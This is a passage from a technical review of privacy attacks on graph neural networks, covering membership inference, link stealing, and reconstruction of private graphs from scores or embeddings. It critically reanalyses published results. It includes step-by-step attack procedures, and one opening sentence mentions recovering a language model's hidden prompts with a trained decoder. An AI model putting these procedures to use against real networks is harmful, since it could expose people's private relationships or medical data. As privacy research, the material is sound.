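Learned decoders work well in other fields. Nazir and colleagues trained one on 2 million prompts to recover the prompts given to a language model. It recovered 51% of the test prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method of the same kind. The attacker could collect training examples from the target model itself by sending it any prompt and recording the output. An attacker who wants hidden vectors can't do this, because a black-box service doesn't return them. The examples have to come from a shadow model, which requires several assumptions.

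The shadow data must resemble the target's. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of attacks that reconstruct private data, warns that in fields such as healthcare an attacker may have no suitable graph. The shadow model should also have the same architecture and number of hidden units as the target model.

Even with a perfect match in both respects, the shadow and target models may use different coordinates for their embeddings. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their weights, leaves every score unchanged but turns a hidden vector of (4, 1) into (1, 4). Two models trained from different random starting points can easily differ in this way. The decoder learns the shadow model's coordinates, and an attacker cannot tell from the target's scores how to convert them to the target's. The decoder's output could still be useful for comparing nodes, or as input to a second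 decoder trained on the same shadow model to predict edges.

A decoder can't recover the 26 invisible directions either. A decoder trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average hidden vector of shadow nodes with similar scores. Its output will look plausible, but it will always produce the same reconstruction for two people with the same scores, however much their real hidden vectors differ.

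A related approach is to copy the whole model. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trained copies of GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN models on the targets' responses, which could be confidence scores. The copies' predictions agreed closely with the targets', even when the attacker started with no edges. The attacker can read every hidden vector in a copy, but these vectors may not match the target's even when the predictions agree closely, again because of the swapped units and the invisible directions.

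Attacks on graph neural networks generally assume that the attacker already has the embeddings. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares eight methods for reconstructing private graphs, none of which recovers embeddings from confidence scores. Duddu and colleagues also trained a decoder on a separate graph, but it reconstructs edges from embeddings that the owner has released.

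Keji and Dibbo (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models*, object that access to the target graph's embeddings can be unrealistic, but one of their two attacks queries a model that returns embeddings. *LinkThief* (2024) works without embeddings from the target because it uses confidence scores directly in place of node features.

The method for recovering a graph neural network's logits from its confidence scores follows directly from the softmax formula, and the same calculation has worked on image classifiers. Recovering the network's hidden vectors from scores alone is still only a theoretical possibility, and the dimension argument rules out full recovery for models with few classes.

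### Do cautious scores hide membership?

If an unsuitable temperature can distort an embedding, it might also make members harder to recognise. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Based on Graph Neural Network Model Calibration* that graph neural networks are often underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their scores suggest. They argue that this underconfidence prevents attackers from using all the information in the scores, so attacks miss many members.

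Hsu and colleagues trained GCN and GAT models on seven graphs and found that the models tended to be underconfident, although predictions on one graph of physics authors were well calibrated. A model can also be underconfident overall but overconfident about some of its nodes. In *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a GCN trained on Pubmed. Its high-confidence predictions were too confident for the quarter of nodes with the most edges, and the standard calibration methods made them even more confident.

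Xie and colleagues calibrate a model by changing the graph it trains on. An attention mechanism separates the parts of the graph that help to determine a node's label from the parts that are merely correlated with it. The method then adjusts for the second kind and produces a new training graph. Both the target model and the shadow model train on graphs produced in this way, and the rest of the attack follows the usual shadow-model steps. The table shows the attack's accuracy without and with calibration in one of their two settings, as reported by Xie and colleagues:

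| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.763 → 0.926 | 0.721 → 0.911 | 0.825 → 0.905 | 0.806 → 0.914 |
| Citeseer | 0.860 → 0.918 | 0.772 → 0.857 | 0.858 → 0.933 | 0.863 → 0.930 |
| Pubmed | 0.647 → 0.750 | 0.593 → 0.642 | 0.554 → 0.748 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| Flickr | 0.774 → 0.841 | 0.601 → 0.786 | 0.689 → 0.732 | 0.877 → 0.907 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 cases, by an average of 9.5 percentage points. An ordinary attacker could not obtain these large gains, because someone with black-box access can't choose the graph that the target model trains on. But model owners could create the risk themselves. For example, a hospital that calibrates its model in this way, perhaps to give doctors more reliable probabilities, could make its patients easier to identify.

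The results also don't establish that flat confidence scores were obscuring the signal. If they were, an attacker could often correct for this without changing the target model. Raising each score to a chosen power and rescaling so that the scores add up to 1 has the same effect as changing the temperature. For example, squaring 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 and rescaling gives back 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly adjusts a language model's temperature after training to amplify small differences between members and non-members.

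With two classes, changing a shared temperature doesn't change the AUC of an attack that ranks nodes by their top score, because the nodes stay in the same order. With more classes, the order can change, and an attack classifier may learn more easily from sharper scores, but the scores still contain the same information.

The new training graph, by contrast, gives the target model different weights, so it may memorise more about its members. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from the opposite premise, that attackers exploit a model's overconfidence. The two views are compatible if what matters is the difference in confidence between members and non-members, since a model can have low confidence overall and still be noticeably more confident about its members.

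Another explanation, from Xie and colleagues, is that calibration helps the shadow model imitate the target. For GraphSAGE on Cora, the difference between the two models' test accuracies fell from 4.92 to 0.80 percentage points. But for SGC on Cora it grew from 0.47 to 1.70 points, and the difference in training accuracy also grew. The attack's accuracy still rose from 0.806 to 0.914, which better imitation can't explain. A clearer test would keep the target's weights fixed and change only the temperature of its scores.

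## Inferring edges by comparing nodes' scores

An attacker who can't recover a node's hidden vector may still be able to infer which nodes are connected. Message passing mixes each node's features into its neighbors' scores, so connected nodes tend to get similar scores. In the simplest attack, the attacker compares two nodes' scores and guesses that the nodes are connected if the scores are close enough.

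Suppose a one-layer model averages each person's features with those of their contacts. Ana and Ben have met, and each has three other contacts whom the other has not met. Each of their averages covers five people, including both Ana and Ben, so two fifths of each average is identical, however different Ana and Ben are. If they had never met and shared no contacts, their averages would have nobody in common. If they had never met but each had four contacts, one of them shared, their averages would have one person in five in common, so a shared contact can look like a weak edge. Edges are also harder to detect among people with many contacts. If Ana and Ben had met but each had 98 other contacts, none shared, their averages would have only 2 of 100 people in common.

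### Link stealing

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) attacks transductive models. The attacker submits only a node's identifier, and the service calculates the scores using the whole private graph, including the edge the attacker wants to find. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know any node's neighbourhood.

A common way to compare two score vectors $p$ and $q$ is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

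$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

Suppose Ana's scores are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Ben's are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The dot product of their scores is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49, and the product of the vectors' lengths is 0.735 × 0.678 = 0.498. Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine similarity of 0.98. If Dev's scores are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), his similarity to Ana is 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.33. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker would connect Ana to Ben but not to Dev.

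He, Jia and colleagues tested eight distance measures on eight datasets. Correlation, which subtracts each vector's mean before calculating the cosine, worked best throughout, and cosine came second. In the example, correlation gives 0.97 for Ana and Ben and −0.74 for Ana and Dev. On Citeseer, the AUC was 0.959 with correlation, 0.946 with cosine and 0.801 with the Canberra distance. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures leakage with this kind of attack but uses Manhattan and Euclidean distances, so it may understate the risk.

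The attacker may also have up to three kinds of background knowledge: the target's node features, part of its graph, and a shadow dataset with its own graph. In most of these cases, the attacker trains a classifier on several distances at once. The table gives the AUC on Citeseer and on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. It omits the attacker who has only the node features.

| Knowledge besides the scores | Citeseer | ENZYMES |
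|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| Shadow dataset | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| Part of the graph | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| Part of the graph and shadow dataset | 0.967 | 0.741 |
| Features and shadow dataset | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| Features and part of the graph | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.698 |

Knowing some of the edges helped the attacker most. Adding a shadow dataset made the attack worse, because the shadow and target datasets have different numbers of classes, so the attacker has to drop the inputs that compare scores class by class.

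The rows with a shadow dataset also show only the best result from seven choices of that dataset. On Citeseer, only Cora gave a better result than using no shadow dataset. The other six gave AUCs between 0.80 and 0.94, and an attacker who knew none of Citeseer's edges could not have known for sure which dataset to use.

### Connected, or just similar?

Two papers on the same subject use similar words and are more likely to cite each other. Even a model that ignored citations would probably give them similar scores. So a high AUC might mean only that similar nodes tend to be connected, in which case an attacker who had the features could have guessed those edges without querying the model.

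He, Jia and colleagues tested whether an edge brings two nodes' scores together by comparing the graph neural network with a reference model, an ordinary neural network trained on the same features and labels but without the graph. If it does, the two scores should be closer in the graph neural network than in the reference model. The attacker can therefore subtract the distance between the scores in one model from the distance in the other to remove the effect of the features.

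They compared this difference, which was meant to isolate the effect of the edge, with three simpler signals: the distance between the nodes' features, between their scores from the target, and between their scores from the reference model. The difference was not the best signal on any of the eight datasets. The features worked best on six, and the target's scores worked best on the other two.

This supports the objection on most of the datasets, although a signal can add information without being the best one by itself. Citeseer is an exception, since an attacker with only the scores reached an AUC of 0.959 there, compared with 0.878 for one with only the features.

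An attacker who relies on similarity also misses edges between nodes with different scores. *LinkThief* tries to find these edges by adding information about the structure around each pair, but its attacker needs a leaked part of the target graph. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that leakage depends on the combination of a graph's homophily and the way the model uses neighbours, and that labels are an unreliable guide to edges when connected nodes tend to belong to different classes.

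### When similarity provably reveals edges

Random features provide a cleaner test, because people with similar features are then no more likely to be connected. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, analysed this case for a simplified model with no non-linear steps:

$$H = \left((D+I)^{-1}(A+I)\right)^L XW$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $I$ adds each node to its own neighbourhood, $D$ contains the number of edges at each node, $X$ contains the features, and $W$ contains the weights. Each of the $L$ layers averages a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors. The attacker compares the rows of $H$ by cosine or correlation and applies the same threshold to every pair.

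Their first theorem covers sparse graphs with $n$ nodes. It makes three assumptions:

- Each node's expected number of neighbours is at most a constant times $\log n$.
- The number of features is much larger than $(C\log n)^{6L+2}\log n$, where $C$ is a constant.
- The weights do not stretch some directions far more than others.

With probability at least $1 - 2/n^2$, there is then a threshold at which the attacker finds every edge and the false positive rate is at most

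$$\frac{(C\log n)^{2L}}{n}$$

The AUC therefore approaches 1 as the graph grows, even though the features carry no information about which nodes are connected. This answers the objection in principle, because averaging over neighbours is enough to reveal edges.

But the theorem doesn't apply directly to real models. For a two-layer model on a graph of Cora's size, the second assumption would require far more than 30 trillion features if $C$ were 1, and Cora has 1,433. Wu, Fang and colleagues attribute this requirement to their method of proof, and their experiments recovered edges well without meeting it. The theorem also assumes that output vectors have one entry per feature, whereas a model for Cora returns only seven scores.

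Their second theorem shows that the attack fails on some dense graphs. The nodes belong to $K$ groups of equal size. Two nodes are connected with probability $p$ if they are in the same group and $q$ if they are not, and $p$ does not shrink as the graph grows. With enough random features and no learned weights, at least one of these statements holds for any fixed threshold between 0 and 1:

- The false positive rate is at least $(1-p)/2K$, and the attacker misses at least $q/2$ of the edges.
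- The false positive rate is at least $(1-p)/2K + (1-q)/2$.
- The attacker misses at least $p/2K + q/2$ of the edges.

For example, with two groups, $p$ = 0.5 and $q$ = 0.1, the attacker either has a false positive rate of at least 12.5% and misses at least 5% of edges, has a false positive rate of at least 57.5%, or misses at least 17.5% of edges. A larger graph doesn't remove these errors, because each average then includes so many neighbours that all nodes in a group get nearly the same vector. The attacker can tell which nodes belong to the same group, but not which of them are connected.

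### Cora's 3.67 million pairs

Even a very high AUC may not be enough to find edges reliably, because almost all pairs of nodes are unconnected. Cora's 2,708 papers form 3,665,278 pairs, but only 5,429 of those pairs (about 1 in 675) are connected. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who tested every pair would report about 36,600 false edges. Even if the attacker found every real edge, only 13% of the reported edges would be real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.15%.

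He, Jia and colleagues tested equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, and chose the AUC partly because it doesn't depend on that balance. They also proposed setting a threshold by grouping the distances into two clusters and treating pairs in the cluster with smaller distances as edges. On Citeseer, this gave a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.991, which implies a false positive rate of about 27%. At those rates, an attacker testing every pair in a graph like Cora would find 5,380 real edges and report about 976,000 false ones.

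Like the attack on cliques and paths, this one is better suited to checking a suspected edge than to searching a whole graph for edges. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) still uses a balanced test, measuring edge attacks on 500 connected and 500 unconnected pairs of nodes.

The same problem limits what the theorem about sparse graphs guarantees. There are about $n^2/2$ unconnected pairs, so the theorem's bound allows up to about $n(C\log n)^{2L}/2$ false edges. For a two-layer model, this limit grows as $n(\log n)^4$, while the expected number of real edges grows no faster than $n\log n$. The theorem therefore allows the AUC to approach 1 while false edges outnumber real ones by a growing margin, although the actual number of false edges may be much lower than the bound.

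### Changing one node and watching another

In *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021), the attacker changes one person's features and checks whether another person's scores change. If they do, some path in the graph must carry information from the first person to the second. This signal doesn't depend on whether the two people are similar.

In their example, one division of a company has users' features and another has the private social network. The first division sends features to the second, which runs the model on its own graph and returns the outputs. The attack has four steps:

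1. Send the features of everyone of interest and record the outputs.
2. Multiply one person's features by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small, and send everything again.
3. Divide each other person's change in output by $\Delta$. The length of the resulting vector is the first person's influence on them.
4. Repeat this for everyone, rank all pairs by influence, and label the highest-ranked pairs as edges. The attacker chooses how many from an estimate of the graph's density, meaning the share of pairs that have an edge.

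In the chain where Ana met Ben, Ben met Chloe and Chloe met Dev, suppose each layer of a two-layer model averages each person's value with their contacts' values. Raising Ben's value by 1 increases Ana's output by 5/12, or 0.42. Raising Chloe's value by 1 increases it by 1/6, or 0.17, and raising Dev's has no effect because he is three edges away. The attacker can therefore rule out most pairs, including people with identical features who are far apart in the graph.

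The ranking of the remaining pairs can still be wrong because the attack multiplies features by a fixed factor, so larger features produce larger changes. If Chloe's value were three times Ben's, her measured influence on Ana would be 0.50 and Ben's would be 0.42, and the attacker would choose the wrong person.

The tests covered all pairs among 500 sampled nodes, so the precision figures reflect how rare edges are in the graphs. Given the correct density, LinkTeller had a precision of 72% and a recall of 79% on a graph of Russian users of the streaming service Twitch, and 90% and 92% on a graph of protein interactions. When the attacker assumed four times the true number of edges on the Twitch graph, recall rose to 98% but precision fell to 23%.

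Comparing scores by correlation found almost no edges in these tests. The Twitch graphs may be an unfair test of correlation because the model sorts users into only two classes. The correlation between two vectors of two numbers can only be 1 or −1, so it can't rank the pairs. But correlation also had a precision of only 0.3% on the protein graph, which has many labels.

LinkTeller's attacker does not need to know any node's neighbours, because the model's owner holds the full graph and uses it to answer every query. If the attacker had to supply the edges, one node's features could affect another's scores only through those edges, so the attack would reveal nothing new. The attacker must be able to query the same nodes repeatedly with altered features. The attack recovers edges from the graph the owner uses to answer queries, which may not be the graph the model was trained on.

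### When the attacker supplies the neighbourhood

*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this harder case. To infer whether two nodes shared an edge in the training graph, the attacker queries the model once for each node. Each query contains the node's features and possibly its neighbourhood within one or two edges, but never the edge in question. A classifier trained on a shadow model then compares the two score vectors.

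The table shows AUCs when both the target and the shadow model were GraphSAGE. Cora-ML is a different version of Cora with 2,995 papers, and DBLP is another citation network. The column for known edges uses standard measures such as the number of common neighbours, without the model's scores.

| Dataset | Features only | Known edges only | Scores, 0-hop | Scores, 1-hop | Scores, 2-hop | Features, edges and 2-hop scores |
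|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.909 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.939 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.929 |
| Amazon-Photo | 0.813 | 0.930 | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.946 |
| Amazon-Computers | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.940 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.930 |

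Knowing each node's immediate neighbours raised the AUC by about 0.02 on average, and knowing those within two edges added almost nothing more. On the two Amazon graphs, an attacker who knew the surrounding edges did better by counting common neighbours than by using the model's scores alone. Combining the sources worked better still, and the best combination for each dataset beat the best attack without scores by 0.065 on average.

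The 0-hop results again raise the question of whether the model reveals edges or only similarity between nodes. Even when the query includes no neighbours, comparing nodes' scores infers edges better than comparing their features alone on four of the six datasets. Wu, He and colleagues take this as evidence that the model leaks information about its training edges.

Another explanation is that nodes in the same class tend to be connected, and the model, unlike the features-only attack, has learned which features indicate which class. When the target returned only the predicted class, the score-based attack's AUC fell by at most 5.8 percentage points on DBLP and Pubmed and barely changed on the other datasets. Much of the signal may therefore be that two nodes belong to the same class. A fairer baseline would use the scores of an ordinary neural network trained on the same labels without edges,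 like the reference model in the earlier study.

Wu, He and colleagues also examined the tenth of edges joining the nodes with the least similar features. Comparing scores found an unusually large share of these edges that comparing features missed, and they suggest that the model may have memorised them. Some of this difference is inevitable, because an attack that relies on similar features will miss many edges chosen for joining dissimilar nodes.

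### Targets the attacker can't query

*GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2025) returns to services that hold the full graph, but its attacker can't query the target nodes. Instead, the attacker adds nodes to the graph and observes those. For example, a healthcare provider might register new patients and book appointments for them with other providers.

To test whether provider T is connected to provider C, the attacker links one added patient to T and two to C. The attacker then changes the features of one of the patients added to C and measures how much the scores of the other two added patients change. The second patient added to C is always two edges from the altered one, so the change in that patient's scores indicates how strongly C passes information on. To correct for that strength, the attacker divides the change in the scores of T's added patient by the change in the scores of C's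 second one. A high ratio suggests an edge between T and C.

The change has to travel three edges, from the altered patient to C, then to T, then to T's patient. It can't travel that far in a two-layer model. Song, Kabir and Mehnaz mainly attacked four-layer models, so their results don't apply to the two-layer models in most of the earlier experiments.

They also criticise earlier tests for choosing unconnected pairs at random, because most such pairs are so far apart that nearly any attack can reject them. They instead compare each target's direct neighbours with all the nodes exactly two edges away, which share at least one neighbour with the target. In this harder test, attacks based on similar scores had F1 scores of only about 0.2. LinkTeller's F1 score exceeded 0.8 against GCN but fell to about 0.5 against GAT, even though its AUCs there were between 0.76 and 0.94. The ratio attack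 had an F1 score of at least 0.8 across the static graphs and architectures.

That figure assumes the attacker knows how many of the tested pairs have edges. On LastFM, Song, Kabir and Mehnaz also let the attacker set the threshold from a fifth of the target's known connections. Precision was then 0.94 to 0.99 and recall 0.65 to 0.70, for F1 scores of about 0.78 to 0.82. Such an attacker would miss about a third of the edges but could be confident about those they reported.

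If other people change the graph during the attack, the size of a score change becomes unreliable because someone else may have caused it. In this case, the attacker repeats the queries up to 15 times and checks whether the scores of T's patient and C's second patient change in the same direction across the classes. This attack reached F1 scores of up to 0.8 on changing graphs, including records of airport flights and a financial network. When the researchers added or changed many edges around the target, the attack's F1 score fell to about 0.4.

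## Reconstructing a whole graph from embeddings or predictions

Graph reconstruction can mean two things. An attacker who already knows who is in a network may want to find out which of those people are connected. An attacker may instead want a graph with the same general shape as the private one, for example with the same number of edges and the same mix of popular and isolated people. An attack can reproduce this general shape perfectly without revealing who is connected to whom.

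In the earlier chain from Ana to Ben to Chloe to Dev, three of the six possible pairs have met. Suppose an attacker reports the other three pairs instead: Ana and Chloe, Ana and Dev, and Ben and Dev. Every reported edge is false, but together they also form a chain, from Chloe to Ana to Dev to Ben. The reported graph therefore has the same number of edges as the true one, the same numbers of people with one contact and with two, and no triangles.

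In a social network, only the edges expose anyone's relationships, although the owner may want to keep the graph's statistics secret too. In a molecule, by contrast, the atoms have no names, so an attacker who obtains a graph with exactly the right structure has recovered everything. Similar statistics are still not enough. For example, decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbon atoms joined by eleven bonds, and in both, two carbons have three carbon neighbours and eight have two. But decalin is two six-sided rings that share a side, while bicyclopentyl is two five-sided rings joined by a bond.

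### Multiplying node embeddings

The reconstruction attack of Duddu and colleagues aims at the edges. Their attacker has the embedding of every node in a private graph because the owner has released them, perhaps so that others can use them for further analysis. The attacker also has an auxiliary graph from the same source, which shares no nodes with the target. The attack has two steps:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder on the auxiliary graph. The encoder is a GCN that produces node embeddings. The decoder takes the dot product of each pair of embeddings as its estimate of that pair's entry in the adjacency matrix. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated matrix and the real one.
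2. Apply the decoder to the released embeddings to estimate the private adjacency matrix.

If Ana's embedding is (2, 1), Ben's is (1, 2) and Dev's is (−1, 1), the dot product is 4 for Ana and Ben and −1 for Ana and Dev. The attacker would therefore connect Ana to Ben first.

A dot-product decoder has no weights to adjust, so training on the auxiliary graph can't change how it ranks the released embeddings. Yet the AUC on Cora rose from 0.65 to 0.76 when the attacker's knowledge grew to half of the target graph. Some of the increase may come from testing on different nodes. More likely, the embeddings under attack came from the attacker's own encoder, which had more training data. In that case, the experiment measured how well an encoder trained to reveal edges does so on new nodes, not how much another owner's embeddings leak.

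The reported results are also hard to reconcile. The AUC was 0.65 on Cora and Citeseer and 0.94 on Pubmed, but the accuracy of predicting individual edges was 91% on Cora, 93% on Citeseer and only 57% on Pubmed. A badly chosen threshold could explain the low accuracy on Pubmed. On Cora, however, an attack that is right for 91% of an equal mix of connected and unconnected pairs must have an AUC of at least 0.81. The 91% probably comes from a test with many more unconnected pairs than connected ones. Duddu and colleagues compare it with a guess that is right 50% of the time, but an attacker who answered "no edge" for every pair in Cora would be right 99.85% of the time.

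### Finding edges without querying the model

*Finding MNEMON* (2022) describes an attack, MNEMON, that needs only the embeddings and a rough idea of where they came from. The attacker never queries the model and trains no shadow model. The attack works as follows:

1. Estimate the average number of edges per node from public graphs of the same kind. For Cora, samples from two other citation networks gave 4.6, which the attacker rounds up to 5. The true figure is about 4.
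2. Draw a first guess at the graph, in which nodes with similar embeddings are more likely to be connected.
3. Use the current guess to learn a measure of distance that suits these particular embeddings.
4. Pass the graph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Training favours graphs that are easy to rebuild, that connect nodes with similar embeddings, and that give every node at least one edge but few nodes a great many.
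5. Combine the rebuilt graph with the first guess, and repeat steps 3 to 5, up to 400 times.

The learned distance between nodes $u$ and $v$ is

$$\phi(h_u,h_v) = 1 - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\cos\left(w_i \circ h_u,\ w_i \circ h_v\right)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and each $w_i$ is a list of learned weights. The weights let the attacker emphasise the entries that best distinguish connected nodes. A fixed distance can miss edges in sparse parts of a graph. For example, if two tightly connected groups are joined by a long chain, the embeddings within each group lie close together, while neighbours along the chain lie much further apart.

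The experiments compared MNEMON with three simpler attacks. The first predicts edges between the pairs of nodes whose embeddings have the highest dot products, using the same decoder as Duddu and colleagues. The second connects each node to the nodes with the nearest embeddings. The third adapts a method for inverting embeddings that originally required information about how the owner produced them. The table gives the results for GCN embeddings of Cora. The triangle error is the difference between the numbers of triangles in the reconstructed and true graphs, divided by the true number. The clustering error is calculated in the same way from the average clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are themselves connected.

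| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Triangle error | Clustering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dot products | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 6.39 | 0.65 |
| Inverted embeddings | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.416 | 2.17 | 0.29 |
| MNEMON | 0.462 | 0.506 | 0.483 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

The inverted embeddings gave the graph most like the real one by the last two columns, but they revealed less than 3% of the edges. MNEMON found half of the edges, but its graph had almost twice as many triangles as the real one. The two goals also conflicted on a Facebook friendship graph with embeddings from Node2Vec, a method based on random walks. MNEMON had a slightly higher F1 score there than nearest neighbours (0.477 compared with 0.467), but a much larger triangle error (0.55 compared with 0.05).

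MNEMON's precision on Cora is impressive for an attacker who wants edges, because the test covers all possible pairs of nodes instead of a balanced sample. But most of this success comes from the simple nearest-neighbour method. Across four datasets and four kinds of embedding, MNEMON's F1 scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.61. On Facebook, they were only 2% to 8% higher than those of the nearest-neighbour method.

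*Finding MNEMON* also reports the relative Frobenius error, which counts every missed or false edge equally. The paper groups this measure with the triangle and clustering errors, but it measures how well the attack recovers the exact edges. It is also a poor guide to privacy. A graph with no edges would get an error of exactly 1, and MNEMON's error was above 1 in 11 of 16 cases. An empty graph would therefore usually score better than MNEMON's reconstruction, even when the attack had exposed half of the relationships in the network.

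The dot products did much worse than nearest neighbours, though both methods used the same embeddings, probably because a dot product grows with the length of the vectors. The vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3) have a dot product of 7 despite pointing in quite different directions, while two identical copies of (1, 0) have a dot product of only 1. If a few nodes have long embeddings, pairs of those nodes can fill the whole list. The reported graph would then be a dense cluster, which fits its excess of triangles. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this by using cosine similarity and choosing edges separately for each node.

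These results don't establish how much a classifier's embeddings would leak. The GCN in the experiments was trained to predict edges, which encouraged similar embeddings for connected nodes. The other three embedding methods used only the edges as input. A classifier that predicts which patients will infect others has to separate patients by outcome, so its embeddings could contain less information about who met whom.

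### What one graph embedding reveals

A graph classifier's embedding gives the attacker much less information, because pooling combines all the nodes into a single vector. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests three attacks on 192-dimensional vectors of this kind. The attacker also has other graphs from the same source and can query the target's embedding model on them to get pairs of graphs and embeddings to learn from.

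The first attack infers basic properties of a graph, such as the number of nodes and edges. The attacker divides each property's range into two to eight bins and trains a classifier to choose the right one. Zhang and colleagues summarise the best accuracy as 0.89, but report 0.904 for the number of nodes in DD, a set of protein graphs. The 0.904 is for two bins, so the attacker learns only whether a graph is in the larger or smaller bin, and guessing would be right half the time. The attack was less accurate with more bins. It was also less accurate when the model averaged its node embeddings, and sometimes hardly better than guessing. This makes sense for the number of nodes, since averaging hides a graph's size.

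In the second attack, the attacker has a large subgraph and wants to know whether it is part of the target graph. A second network embeds the subgraph. The attacker subtracts this embedding from the target's embedding and gives the difference to a classifier trained jointly with the second network. The best AUC was 0.98, on DD, for subgraphs with 80% of the target's nodes. With one common combination of pooling and sampling, the AUCs on five datasets ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 for subgraphs of that size, and from 0.64 to 0.82 for subgraphs with 20% of the nodes.

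Even the high scores don't prove that the attack can verify exact containment. The subgraphs in the negative examples came from different graphs, so the classifier could succeed by comparing the overall composition of the target and the subgraph. But a drug company's rival might have a fragment that differs from the real one by a single bond. To test whether the attack could help in that case, an experimenter would have to alter a few edges in real subgraphs and check whether the classifier rejected them.

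The third attack tries to rebuild the graph. The attacker trains an autoencoder on the auxiliary graphs and keeps its decoder, which turns a graph embedding into an adjacency matrix. The atoms in a molecule have no natural order, so the decoder could produce the right structure with its rows and columns reordered. Before calculating the error, the attacker looks for the best match between the nodes of the real and rebuilt graphs. The attacker then fine-tunes the decoder on embeddings from the target model.

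The matching step needs time and memory proportional to $n^4$ for a graph with $n$ nodes. That value is about 810,000 for a molecule with 30 atoms and about 54 trillion for Cora, so Zhang and colleagues used only datasets whose graphs have tens of nodes.

Zhang and colleagues judged the rebuilt graphs by how similar they were to the originals, and didn't report how many edges were right. One measure was the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels and then compares the labels in the two graphs. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two different graphs can score 1, although Zhang and colleagues describe that score as a perfect match. For example, if the node labels start out identical, the method can't distinguish the carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl.

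They also compared the distributions of four statistics. For two sets of molecules, the cosine similarity of the clustering coefficients was 0.999. But triangles are rare in molecules, so nearly every atom has a clustering coefficient of zero, and almost any plausible molecule would score well. Degree distributions, which describe how many edges the nodes have, were harder to match, with a similarity between 0.45 and 0.52 on ENZYMES. The main results lack a comparison with a random molecule from the attacker's own data, which might have scored nearly as high without any information from the embedding.

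### Who can see an embedding?

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker with embeddings has black-box access. Duddu and colleagues classify access to node embeddings as white-box in their membership attack. Zhang and colleagues call their attacker black-box because it can't read the model's parameters. *Finding MNEMON* uses the same term for an attacker who can't even query the model.

The possible attacks depend on what the service returns. If a hospital's model returns only confidence scores, an attacker must recover embeddings from those scores before using any of the attacks on embeddings. As explained earlier, this is possible for centred logits but usually not for hidden vectors. MNEMON could take the logits as input, but a classifier for Cora produces only seven per node, while MNEMON's tests used embeddings with 64 to 256 numbers.

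Graph owners may share embeddings because embeddings seem less sensitive than the graph. *Finding MNEMON* gives the example of a company that keeps data on its customers' friendships in one department and data on their purchases in another. To train a joint recommendation system, the first department sends embeddings to the second, where an employee could leak them. An outside analytics provider might also receive embeddings, or a researcher might accidentally publish a notebook containing them.

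Embeddings can also expose graphs that the model never trained on. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues targeted graphs from a part of each dataset that they had not used to train the embedding model. A hospital that uploads an embedding of a new patient's brain network could therefore reveal something about that patient, even if the model had memorised nothing.

### Searching for the edges that fit the model

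An attacker with white-box access can instead start with a guess at the adjacency matrix, run the target model on it, and keep adjusting the guess. GraphMI, a method from 2021, assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and the features and labels of its training nodes. As later papers describe it, the attacker searches for the edges that make the model's predictions match those labels as closely as possible:

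$$\hat A = \arg\min_{A'} \sum_v -\log f_\theta(A', X)_{v,y_v}$$

Here $A'$ is a candidate adjacency matrix, $X$ contains the features, and each term in the sum is the model's loss for node $v$ with true label $y_v$. The search lets the entries of $A'$ take any value between 0 and 1 so that it can change them gradually.

This works if the training edges explain the labels better than other edges do. But many graphs can produce the right labels. If most training edges joined people with the same label, connecting everyone who shares a label could make the model's predictions more accurate than the real edges would.

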